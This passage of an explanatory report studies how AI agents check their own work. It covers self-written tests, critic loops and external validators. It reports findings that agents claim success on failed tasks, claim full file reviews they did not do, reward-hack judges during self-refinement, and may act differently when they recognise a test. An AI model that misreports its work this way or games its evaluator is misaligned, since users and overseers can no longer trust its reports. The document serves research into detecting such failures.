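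None of these differences is statistically significant. However, the results for Kimi are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so they don't show that its tests were useless. Agents that wrote no new test files could still run the project's existing tests or try code directly.

The contents of the files help explain the weak effect. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per issue that printed a value and only about five that checked one. A printed value can be very useful for diagnosis, but the model still has to decide whether it is correct, so much of the apparent testing relies on the model's own judgement.

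Tao and colleagues used tests more strictly. A separate agent read the issue and the original code, then wrote a test. The harness accepted the test only if the faulty original code failed it. The repairing agent couldn't change the test and had up to five revisions to pass it.

| Repairing model | Author of the tests | Solved without these tests | Solved with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3.5 35B | 61.2% | 57.3% |
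| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3.5 35B, trained to write tests | 61.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | GPT-5.6 | 61.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 | 81.5% | 85.7% |

The results improve with the quality of the tests. Tao and colleagues counted a test as good if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the official repair. Qwen produced a good test for 22.2% of issues, trained Qwen for 62.2% and GPT-5.6 for 87.8%. A deployed harness has no official repair, so it can check only that a test fails on the faulty code. The test may fail for a reason unrelated to the issue, and the repairing agent may then change correct code to make it pass.

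So a capable model can improve its results with its own tests. But on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, GPT-5.6's tests raised its score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while feedback from the real hidden tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that Pro issues require more separate behaviours than one generated test covers. It's also unclear how much separating test writing from code repair contributed on either set, because the comparison was with agents that received no such test, not with agents that wrote an equally good test while repairing the code.

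### Repeated revision against a critic

A critic's false acceptance rate can rise from one round to the next when the model revises its work to satisfy the critic, because the revisions may move the output towards whatever the critic overrates. The earlier retry calculation left this out because it assumed constant error rates.

Suppose a critic's score is the true quality plus an independent error that varies in the same way. An output that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better. Pursuing a higher score still helps, but half as much as it appears to. Quality falls only if some edits raise the score but lower true quality, and the model keeps making them after the useful edits have run out. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes how optimising hard against a learned scoring model makes true quality peak and then decline in this way.

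In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) looked for reward hacking in an ordinary revision loop, with no training. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. The same model played both author and judge, with separate prompts but the same scoring guide, and revised each essay five times. The author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 sequences per model. Three people scored every version without seeing the other versions in its sequence.

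When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, its scores rose far above those of the human judges, which fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw each essay on its own stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation came from the loop and not just from using a model as judge. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but depth, detail and style stopped improving after one round or got worse.

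The divergence was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the guide in the same way. With only 23 essays in each combination, a non-significant gap doesn't prove that the problem went away. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the scores humans gave its essays rose in the later rounds.

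A published sample run shows that a judge's scores can depend only loosely on the text. One revision reworded the opening and added a few closing sentences on the importance of trust, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The next revision changed nothing, yet the score for detail fell from 9 to 7.

These models are old, and an essay's quality is more open to interpretation than a house rule. For a rule, the equivalent would be a revision that removes the critic's objection but leaves the violation, perhaps by adding a note on why the value is safe. Later work has found related effects in other set-ups. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a self-improving agent that earned a higher score from its judge by changing wording without changing substance. The judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the cases used to tune it but only 51.9% of the full set.

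*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K problems with the model's own approval as the reward. In three of five runs, the share of answers it approved rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%. Approval fell slightly in the other two runs. Training changes the model itself, so it can exploit a judge more thoroughly than five revisions can. In the three runs that used a second model to solve each problem without seeing the answer and then compare results, the number of answers the second model approved stayed within one of the number that were correct.

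A model can sometimes repair the standard it is judged by. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) gave models written criteria with a planted loophole, which they exploited 50% to 70% of the time. Having the models criticise their own output and then rewrite the criteria typically reduced the flaw by more than 90%. This worked when the flaw was visible in the criteria, but if a house rule is missing from the prompt, there is no flawed text for the model to correct.

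## How often do agents report success that did not happen?

An agent's closing message is often the only part of its work that the user reads. Three studies from 2026 compared these messages, or a model's confidence in finished work, with evidence from outside the model. Their main figures range from 3% to 80%, partly because they measure different things. One counts failed tasks that the agent reported as done, another counts reviews that hide the fact that some files were not read, and the third measures how much reviewers overestimate a patch.

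None of these figures is the false acceptance rate of a full self-correction loop. To measure that rate, a harness would have to record whether its check accepted each output, including those the agent later revised, and compare each result with whether the output was actually correct.

### Claims of success and the state of the database

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani analysed 9,876 published runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In these runs, models from eight families handled customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Both benchmarks score a run by the state it ends in, not by what the agent wrote.

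Advani then sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching their closing messages for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, while a phrase such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A manual check of 200 runs agreed with the search 91.5% of the time, but it excluded ambiguous runs.

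| | Runs | Failed runs | Failures reported as success | Reported successes that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The last column is calculated from Advani's counts, assuming that every successful run ended with a claim of success. It is a closer measure of how far a customer can believe an agent that reports the job done. In the airline domain, about one such report in nine was false.

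An agent can report a false success in this sense without writing anything false. If it cancels a booking that the airline's policy doesn't allow it to cancel, it can truthfully report the cancellation and still fail the task. The phrase search doesn't distinguish these cases from those in which the agent reports a refund that never happened.

GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in 30% to 35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen is a reasoning model, but in the failures it reported as successes, it tended to reason that the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

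### The telecom customer who can check

In the airline and shop domains, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the environment and check its state. If the agent wrongly says a fault is fixed, the customer can object, and the agent may then try again or hand the case to a human. This could well reduce false success, and 79% of the failed telecom runs did end in an honest failure.

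But the comparison doesn't establish that checking made the difference, and Advani doesn't claim that it does. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the study and had only 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from those in the other domains in more than what the customer can see.

The phrase list may also suit telecom less well, since it has entries for refunds, bookings and orders but none for a restored connection. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the share would rise only to about 21% even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success.

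### App tasks on older models

The overall rate was higher on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music, where agents reported success in 75.8% of failures. Agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database field, and unit tests check what changed in the apps, so the result doesn't depend on a phrase search. Advani kept two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail" and dropped two that wrote "success" whenever they finished. Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, 1,425 had the status "success".

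Another 1,042 runs with the same two designs stopped without writing a status. If those runs also count as failures, the agents reported about 49% of their failures as successes. Someone relying on the status field would see "success" for 2,014 of the two designs' runs, and 71% of those entries were false.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Agents claimed success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest, and this pattern may last longer than the exact figures. On the easiest tasks, agents that wrongly claimed success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure, so many of the agents that claimed success probably stopped too early.

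### Model judges reading the record

A second model could read the record of a run and decide whether the agent had succeeded. Advani tried this with five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on a sample of 295 customer-service runs. Some prompts supplied a checklist or required a turn-by-turn review, and others left out the agent's closing message or everything it had written to the customer.

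The best combination of judge and input, Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, reached an AUROC of 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance. Many other combinations were within a few points of 0.5. Giving the judges the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help. Sonnet scored 0.63 with it.

Advani attributes this to judges treating confident wording as evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident closings 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. This is probably only part of the reason. Successful runs also tend to end confidently, so wording does little to distinguish them from false successes. Removing the closing message also raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64.

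The judges still had to work out from the tool calls whether the records ended up as they should, and they were evidently poor at that. The study cut tool results to 300 characters when it turned runs into text for its classifiers, and if the judges read the same text, they may also have lacked some of the evidence.

The judges' best score on AppWorld, 0.54, is much less informative because that test included only false successes and honest failures. No run had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored 0.5.

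Simple classifiers that count words and word pairs did better on the customer-service runs, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks excluded from their training data. Advani reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for human review, a classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%.

This second comparison is biased against the judge. The published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, a judge that flags a tenth of the runs can catch at most about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on that proportion, so the classifier's lead in AUROC is real, but the comparison doesn't support the claim that it finds four to eight times as many false successes.

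The classifiers also depend heavily on the vocabulary of the domain they were trained on. AUROC fell below 0.70 when they were trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse.

### Reviews that skip files

An agent can also misreport the work it did, regardless of the result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. In one task, the agent audits a billing service's code for security risks, and in another it vets 240 mathematical proofs before someone signs them off.

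Every task was feasible. The researchers didn't break any tools or withhold any files, and each collection fitted in the context window of every commercial model they tested. In the prompt, they asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

A file counted as opened if a tool result contained at least one line found only in that file, so a keyword search that returned one such line was enough. Even by this generous measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each report with the list of opened files and classified what the agent had disclosed.

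| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together, these groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or 55% of all runs. Both figures include runs in which the agent said nothing about coverage, which is a milder fault than making a false statement. Agents explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs.

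The 12 models misled in different ways. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. All of Claude Opus 5's misleading reviews made an explicit false claim. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim but did not mention the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews.

### False claims and missed defects

Before running any agents, the researchers planted one to four defects in each collection, such as full payment-card numbers in storage or a backup job that reports success when it fails. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

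The false claim itself is unlikely to be why agents missed defects, because agents that admitted the gap missed even more. However, admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. What an agent had read mattered far more than whether it made the false claim. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to identify it had appeared in the tool results, and only 1.8% of the time otherwise.

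But the claim does affect what the user can do about a miss, because a user who reads that the agent skipped part of the code can check that part. Across all runs, agents missed 1,702 of 3,420 chances to report a planted defect, and in 993 of those misses the agent's report hid the fact that it had left files unopened.

Another 342 came from agents that had opened every file, if reading one line counts as opening it. Some of these agents had read very little of each file, and even a full reading may not be enough. In a follow-up, a model was asked to sign off on a single defective proof. When it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly without flagging the change, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line.

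In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues told six models either to do the whole review themselves or to delegate parts of it to subagents, which are agents working under the main one. Using subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. The researchers conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty.

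This is fair as a statement about incomplete reviews, but a user would receive fewer misleading reports, which fell from 46% of all reviews to about 31%. The main agent may also lack information about what its subagents skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

OverclaimBench shows that current agents often misreport their work on long reviews, but its percentages don't apply to agent tasks in general. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The benchmark has only five tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them.

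The rates also don't measure how often the reviews were wrong, since an agent can find or miss defects whether or not it accurately reports how much it read.

### How likely is this patch to work?

A critic has to judge finished work, and *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that. Three models each attempted 100 software issues from SWE-bench Pro. For each patch, a separate agent running the same model then estimated the probability that it was correct. One version of the prompt asked for an ordinary review, and another told the reviewer to look for bugs first.

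| | Patches that worked | Predicted, ordinary review | Predicted, bug-seeking review | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, bug-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Every model greatly overestimated its patches, and an ordinary review barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. The reviewers could read and search the code but couldn't run it, so these results apply only to reviews done without running the code. A reviewer that could run the project's tests might do much better.

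The AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex is far below the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured when GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation. Harder tasks probably explain part of the gap, since a SWE-bench Pro issue requires changes to about four files on average. The 0.99 figure is a poor guide to how well a critic will do on hard problems.

Seeing the patch may not have helped. When the models estimated their chances before any code existed, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, each slightly higher than after an ordinary review. With 100 tasks the differences could be chance, but a reviewer that gained much from reading the patch should have done clearly better with it.

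Estimates during the work were no more useful. Three quarters of the way through a run, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17%, below the true rate. Its confidence had fallen more in runs that succeeded (by 46 percentage points) than in runs that failed (by 38), so a harness that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many successful runs.

Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, Gemini rated GPT's patches at 91% and its own at 72%.

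### What asking for bugs changed

The bug-seeking prompt brought all three models' predictions closer to the truth. This could be because the reviewer found real faults and lowered its estimates mainly for bad patches, or because it became more pessimistic about all patches.

GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount for patches that worked (11 percentage points) and patches that failed (12), and its AUROC didn't improve. A developer could get the same benefit, or more, by rescaling the ordinary estimates, without paying for a bug-seeking review that cost more than twice as much.

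Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. We would expect larger drops for failed patches if the reviewers were finding real faults, but the difference between working and failed patches is not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and 0.09). Kaddour and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that the prompt gives these two models a genuinely better signal.

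One of their examples does show a reviewer finding a real fault. A patch meant to add a new identifier to search results on the OpenLibrary website failed. It had added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and an ordinary reviewer put its chance of success at 85%. The bug-seeking reviewer traced the code further, noticed that the function preparing the output would still leave the field out, and put the chance at 25%.

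Of the three studies, this one also comes closest to measuring a false acceptance rate. If a harness had accepted every patch that the reviewer rated at 70% or higher, an ordinary review would have passed 72% of the failed patches across the three models, and a bug-seeking review would have passed 45%.

Those rates are high, but they come from a single review at one cut-off, and a different cut-off would change them. No agent revised its patch in response to the review, so the study doesn't show how many failed patches a full loop would have repaired or accepted.

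### A house rule that changed the task

A more recent experiment found far fewer false claims, on much smaller tasks. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran four coding agents on small programming tasks in October 2026 and compared their closing messages with the results of hidden tests. In 11 of 504 steps, an agent claimed completion while passing fewer than half of the tests. This count excludes less severe cases, such as an agent that passed 60% of the tests and called the work finished.

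All 11 cases came from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, when the project contained a one-page file of house rules. One rule required payment calls and other requests that a caller might retry to include an idempotency key, a code that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. Codex applied the rule even to requests where the task hadn't mentioned a key. Its own tests passed, but the hidden tests never sent a key, so the program rejected their requests.

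Whether these are false successes is debatable. Under the rules file, agents also had to do exactly what the task asked and, where a requirement was ambiguous, choose the strictest reading consistent with it. Dhuri acknowledges that Codex's reading is defensible, and the hidden tests encode Dhuri's own. The 11 steps also come from only four projects, where later steps inherited the first misreading.

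In every case, though, the user would have received a confident report and a program that rejected ordinary requests. The other three agents read the same file without this problem.

### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies themselves now look for false completion claims. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores them in the system cards, or safety reports, that accompany the release of its Claude 5 models. OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in the coding traffic it examined for the GPT-5.6 system card.

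Digital Applied (2026), citing the Claude Fable 5 card, gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs. These results don't contradict each other because they come from different tests, but a model can evidently summarise code honestly in one setting and misreport a long review in another.

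After OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company tried to stop the behaviour by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. This doesn't show whether the training helped, because nobody ran the same test on a version without it.

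OverclaimBench didn't include two later models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the developers' statements cited here don't give a rate of false completion claims for either. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors because it more often goes along with system prompts asking it to assert things it knows to be false, which is a different fault from claiming unprompted to have finished. In a September 2026 note in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

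A low rate of falsely reported success in a laboratory's own tests would also be hard to interpret if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, investigators judged that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites this figure and argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. Without one, it is unclear whether these tests overstate or understate how honestly the model reports its work in ordinary use.

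## What does a validator built for the task add?

An agent's own report is weak evidence that it has finished a task, and so is the opinion of a second model that reads the record. A harness can instead run an external validator and accept only work that passes. If the validator is sound, the loop must end either in work that meets the constraints the validator covers or in an explicit failure. The success rate then depends on the model, and partly on the information it gets from each rejection.

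### The loop as an algorithm

The harness prompts the model for an output, runs the validators, and gives the model the exact errors. It allows a fixed number of attempts and then hands the task to a person.

```python
def run_loop(task, produce, validators, max_attempts=3):
    history = []
    for _ in range(max_attempts):
        output = produce(task, history)
        errors = []
        for validate in validators:
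            errors = validate(output)
            if errors:
                break
        if not errors:
            return {"status": "accepted", "output": output}
        history.append((output, errors))
    return {"status": "escalated", "output": None, "history": history}
```

The `produce` function calls the model with the task, all earlier attempts and their errors. Each validator returns a list of error messages, and an empty list means the output passed. The loop stops at the first validator that finds an error, so their order matters. For the deployment configuration, the schema check has to come first because the house-rules function would crash if `cpu_limit` were missing.

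The checkout configuration satisfies the schema but breaks both house rules, so the model receives two messages. If the model raises the CPU limit to 1.0 and cuts the timeout to five seconds, the second attempt passes. Unlike the freeCodeCamp tutorial's loop, this one returns no configuration if three attempts fail, so a caller that reads only `output` has nothing to deploy. The person who takes over gets all three attempts with their errors.

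Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, built a harness along these lines. Only its validators can accept an output, so a model's claim to have finished has no effect. They control the loop with ordinary code because a loop run entirely by prompts would require the model to count its attempts and judge whether it has finished while also doing the task. This is a design argument that they didn't test by comparing the two arrangements.

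The agent in *SokoBench* (2026), a study of box-pushing puzzles, also stops after three failed attempts and tells the user that it couldn't find a solution. Other systems allow between two and 15 rounds. With a sound validator, choosing a limit mainly means weighing the computation needed for more attempts against the number of tasks left for a person.

### What different validators can check

| Validator | What it compares | An error it catches | An error it misses |
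|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Fields and values with a formal description | A replica count of 50 | A timeout equal to the interval |
| Rule code | The output with a written rule | A timeout equal to the interval | A file for the wrong service |
| Test run | A program's behaviour with expected results | A function that rejects a valid request | A fault in behaviour that no test exercises |
| Recomputation | A reported result with one calculated from source data | A total for the wrong year | A correct total that answers a different question |
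| Reading back the end state | The records after the agent acts with the records it should have produced | A refund that never happened | A refund made without the required approval |
| Proof checker | Each step of a proof or plan with formal rules | A step whose conditions don't hold | A valid proof of the wrong statement |

Schemas and rule code usually need only the output, so they take the fewest resources to run. A schema mostly describes fields one at a time, so a rule that relates two fields often needs code.

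Reading back the end state requires access to the system the agent changed. If an airline's agent reports a $686 refund, the harness can query the payment records for a refund of that amount on that booking. This would catch a false report of success, but it wouldn't show that $686 was the right amount. Benchmarks such as τ-bench can check that too, because their designers wrote down the correct end state in advance. A deployed harness has to work out the correct end state from the customer's request and the airline's policy.

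Proof checkers check a formal argument step by step. The plan validator VAL checks plans the same way, confirming that each action is possible at its point in the plan and that the goal holds at the end. This method is thorough, but someone must first describe the whole task in a formal language.

Recomputation also takes more preparation than it may seem to. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks numerical answers about company filings in which every reported figure has a machine-readable label for its meaning, period and unit. To check an answer for Apple's total operating expenses in its 2025 financial year, the validator looks up the two components, $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs. It takes the formula from the filing, the question or a documented definition, but never from the answer being checked.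 A solver then tests whether the answer matches the sum, $62,151 million, to within rounding.

VeriFin also abstains when it can't find an unambiguous figure or formula. The harness shouldn't count an abstention as a pass. It should normally send the case straight to a person, because another attempt by the model is unlikely to supply a definition that the filing lacks.

On 600 questions answered by the model Qwen3 30B, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, so about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. The questions suited VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built them from the calculation relationships that companies declare in their filings, which are also the source of many of VeriFin's formulas. However, VeriFin also accepted no answers known to be wrong on two existing question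 sets. Despite these results, it could still accept a wrong answer, because a language model interprets the question and proposes which figures to use.

### LLM-Modulo

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed LLM-Modulo, a general design for loops of this kind. They argued that language models can't reliably make plans or verify them, but can usefully suggest candidates. In their design, a model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. They use "critic" for any check, including an ordinary program.

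Hard critics check that a plan is correct, for example that each action is possible and that the plan stays within its budget. Soft critics assess qualities such as style and may be language models. The loop can return a plan only when every hard critic accepts it, so any guarantee comes from the hard critics alone.

The model also translates its plan into the format each critic needs. A controller combines the critics' objections into a single prompt for the next attempt. An expert approves the critics' rules once for each domain, and the user fills in missing details once for each problem. Neither takes part in the revision rounds, partly to save time and partly because a person who keeps prompting can steer the model to the right answer without realising it.

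The design suits task-specific constraints because a team can add a critic for each rule. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to planning a space mission, where each reviewer can certify only that they have no objection from their own point of view. A plan that passes every critic may still break a rule that none of them covers.

In their tests with VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of a set of delivery problems. It solved about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, where the model rarely proposed a workable plan. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best prompting methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded 0.7% of the time, and automated critics raised performance about sixfold. If that multiple applies to the 0.7%, about 96% of requests still ended without an acceptable plan, but the loop could report each of these failures.

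Some language models can now plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) compared recent models with classical planning programs on 360 newly created tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234, while the much older GPT-3.5 solved none.

Outside software still helps some models more than others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a pipeline built around PDDL, a formal language for planning tasks. With the pipeline, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four sets and over 90% in the fourth, far more than it solved alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the pipeline.

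A validator helps a model reach a correct plan and identifies which plans are correct. As models improve, the first benefit shrinks much more than the second. If a model is right 97% of the time, a validator can raise its score by at most three percentage points, but without one nobody knows which 3% of the plans are wrong. Corrêa also relied on a validation tool to find out which plans worked.

### Turning written rules into checks

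LLM-Modulo still requires someone to produce the hard critics. Many software teams have already written rules for agents working in their code repositories, in files such as AGENTS.md. More than 60,000 public repositories contain such a file. The agent reads the file as part of its prompt, but nothing forces it to follow the rules.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that converts these files into checks. The system first divides each file by its headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model rewrites each instruction as a self-contained rule and selects the kind of check it needs. Claude Opus 4.5 then writes the check and tries it on the repository. Developers can read and edit the code before they use it.

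The rules for Microsoft's code editor VS Code illustrate the four kinds of check:

- One rule forbids the command `npm run compile`. A small program takes the place of `npm` and refuses to run that command.
- Another forbids unnecessary brackets around a function's only parameter. A query searches the code's syntax tree for them.
- A third allows only four subfolders in one part of the project. A check on the map of files and their dependencies finds anything outside them.
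- A fourth says that one component must not use another's storage keys. A language model judges this and issues only a warning, because the rule depends on what the code is for.

The first three run without a language model. The command check also runs before the command does, so it prevents a process violation instead of finding it in the record afterwards. ContextCov interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. For example, it enforces "Use pnpm" by blocking three other package managers everywhere in the project.

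Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 software issues of SWE-bench Lite, which come from 12 Python projects. GPT-5.2 wrote the patches under three conditions. In the first, it only had the rules in its prompt. In the other two, it also received up to five rounds of feedback, from a language model acting as critic in one and from ContextCov in the other.

| | No feedback | Model critic | ContextCov |
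|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with no violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Average violations per patch | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Issues resolved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average feedback rounds | – | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Runs that reached the round limit | – | 28% | 10% |

ContextCov reduced the number of patches with a violation from 99 to 35. The remaining violations all concerned the content of the code rather than forbidden commands or the structure of the project. Generating the feedback took an average of 28 seconds per issue, compared with 134 seconds for the critic.

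These compliance figures come from ContextCov's own checks. The agent in the ContextCov condition could revise its patch until it passed those checks, while the other agents never saw them. The 88.3% therefore measures how often the agent satisfied ContextCov's interpretation of the rules. That interpretation was sometimes wrong. People who reviewed 384 violations the checks had reported in the projects' existing code agreed with 83% of them. Sharma didn't measure how many real violations the checks missed, which matters more for silent failure than false alarms do.

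The rules may also have been easier than real house rules. The projects had no instruction files from the time of the issues, so a language model wrote the files from existing documentation and settings. Those rules are probably more conventional than the ones a company writes in response to agents' repeated mistakes.

### The model critic in ContextCov

Sharma concludes from the 50.3% that a critic makes an agent follow the rules less often than no feedback at all. But the experiment didn't test a model reviewing its own work, because GPT-5.2 wrote the patches and Claude Opus 4.5 criticised them. Opus 4.5 also wrote ContextCov's checks, so the experiment is closer to a comparison between having Opus read every patch against the rules and having it write code once that tests every patch.

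The figure itself may be a mistake. Sharma later had the critic review the final patches from all three conditions. For the patches written with the critic's feedback, the critic passed 151 of 300 and found an average of 1.01 problems per patch, exactly the same figures as the executable checks gave. In the other conditions the two methods disagreed widely. For example, the checks passed 67% of the patches written without feedback, while the critic passed 29%. The exact match could be a coincidence, but more likely someone copied one set of results into the wrong place. If the critic's results replaced those of the checks, the true compliance rate is unknown.

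The resolution figures don't have this problem, because they come from the benchmark's own tests. They show no sign that the critic helped or harmed the agent at fixing bugs. The agent with the critic resolved 23 issues that the agent without feedback didn't, and failed on 25 that the other agent resolved (p = 0.885).

With ContextCov, the agent resolved 22 issues that it missed without feedback, but missed nine that it resolved without feedback (p = 0.031). It also did better with ContextCov than with the critic (p = 0.046). Sharma didn't correct for making three comparisons, and neither result would be statistically significant after the usual correction. We can reasonably conclude that following the rules didn't make the agent much worse at fixing bugs, but not yet that it made the agent better.

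### A spreadsheet check that still uses a model

Dastidar's study measured a validator's contribution separately from the rest of an agent. Dastidar founded and runs Leni, the company that makes the agent, and nobody outside the company has replicated the results.

Leni's agent edits spreadsheets with a library that can write formulas but can't calculate them, so the model doesn't see the values its formulas produce. A server opens the finished workbook in LibreOffice, recalculates it, and reads the values back through a separate route. A small language model trained for this check then compares the values with the task. If it finds a discrepancy, the main model tries to fix it, for at most two rounds.

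The full agent got 91.25% of 400 tasks right, and Claude Opus 4.6 alone got 80.25%. The recalculation check accounted for 1.5 points of this 11-point gain, or six tasks. The other 9.5 points came from the prompts and tools around the model, including instructions to check its own work. The 9.5-point figure may be inflated, because the 80.25% comes from a public leaderboard where the model had a prompt of only three lines.

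The recalculation is exact, but the verdict can be wrong because a language model still decides whether the values are what the task required. The check ran on 397 workbooks and passed 32 of the 40 that were wrong. About 8% of the workbooks it approved were wrong, compared with 10% of all those it checked, so its approval only slightly raised the probability that a workbook was correct. The eight errors it caught were mainly formulas whose values differed from what the model had expected.

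Dastidar hasn't yet classified the 32 misses, so it isn't clear how many a stricter comparison would have caught. But recalculation can show that a cell contains zero, not what it should contain. The validator needs a rule or an independently calculated value for that, as in VeriFin.

In another run, Opus 4.6 compared the values itself, and the check rescued two tasks instead of six. Dastidar attributes the difference to having an independent observer, but the small model also had special training. The study would need to test an independent model without that training to separate the two explanations.

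The 1.5 points don't measure the value of validators in general, because the check had few errors left to find and missed most of them. Dastidar estimates that a perfect comparison could add as many as eight more points.

### What should an error message contain?

An external validator can return a bare rejection, the location of an error, the rule the output broke, or a list of acceptable values. Ray and Goyal compared messages like these in TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. Each of their 50 games had three rooms and a goal that took two steps. The model had to submit a plan of up to four commands and had four attempts.

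In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The original error message was that command 1 was not admissible (the program counts from zero). A more detailed message included the rejected command, "open chest". The most detailed one also listed up to 12 commands the game would accept at that point, including taking the spork from the chest.

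| Games won, out of 50 | Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same with alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
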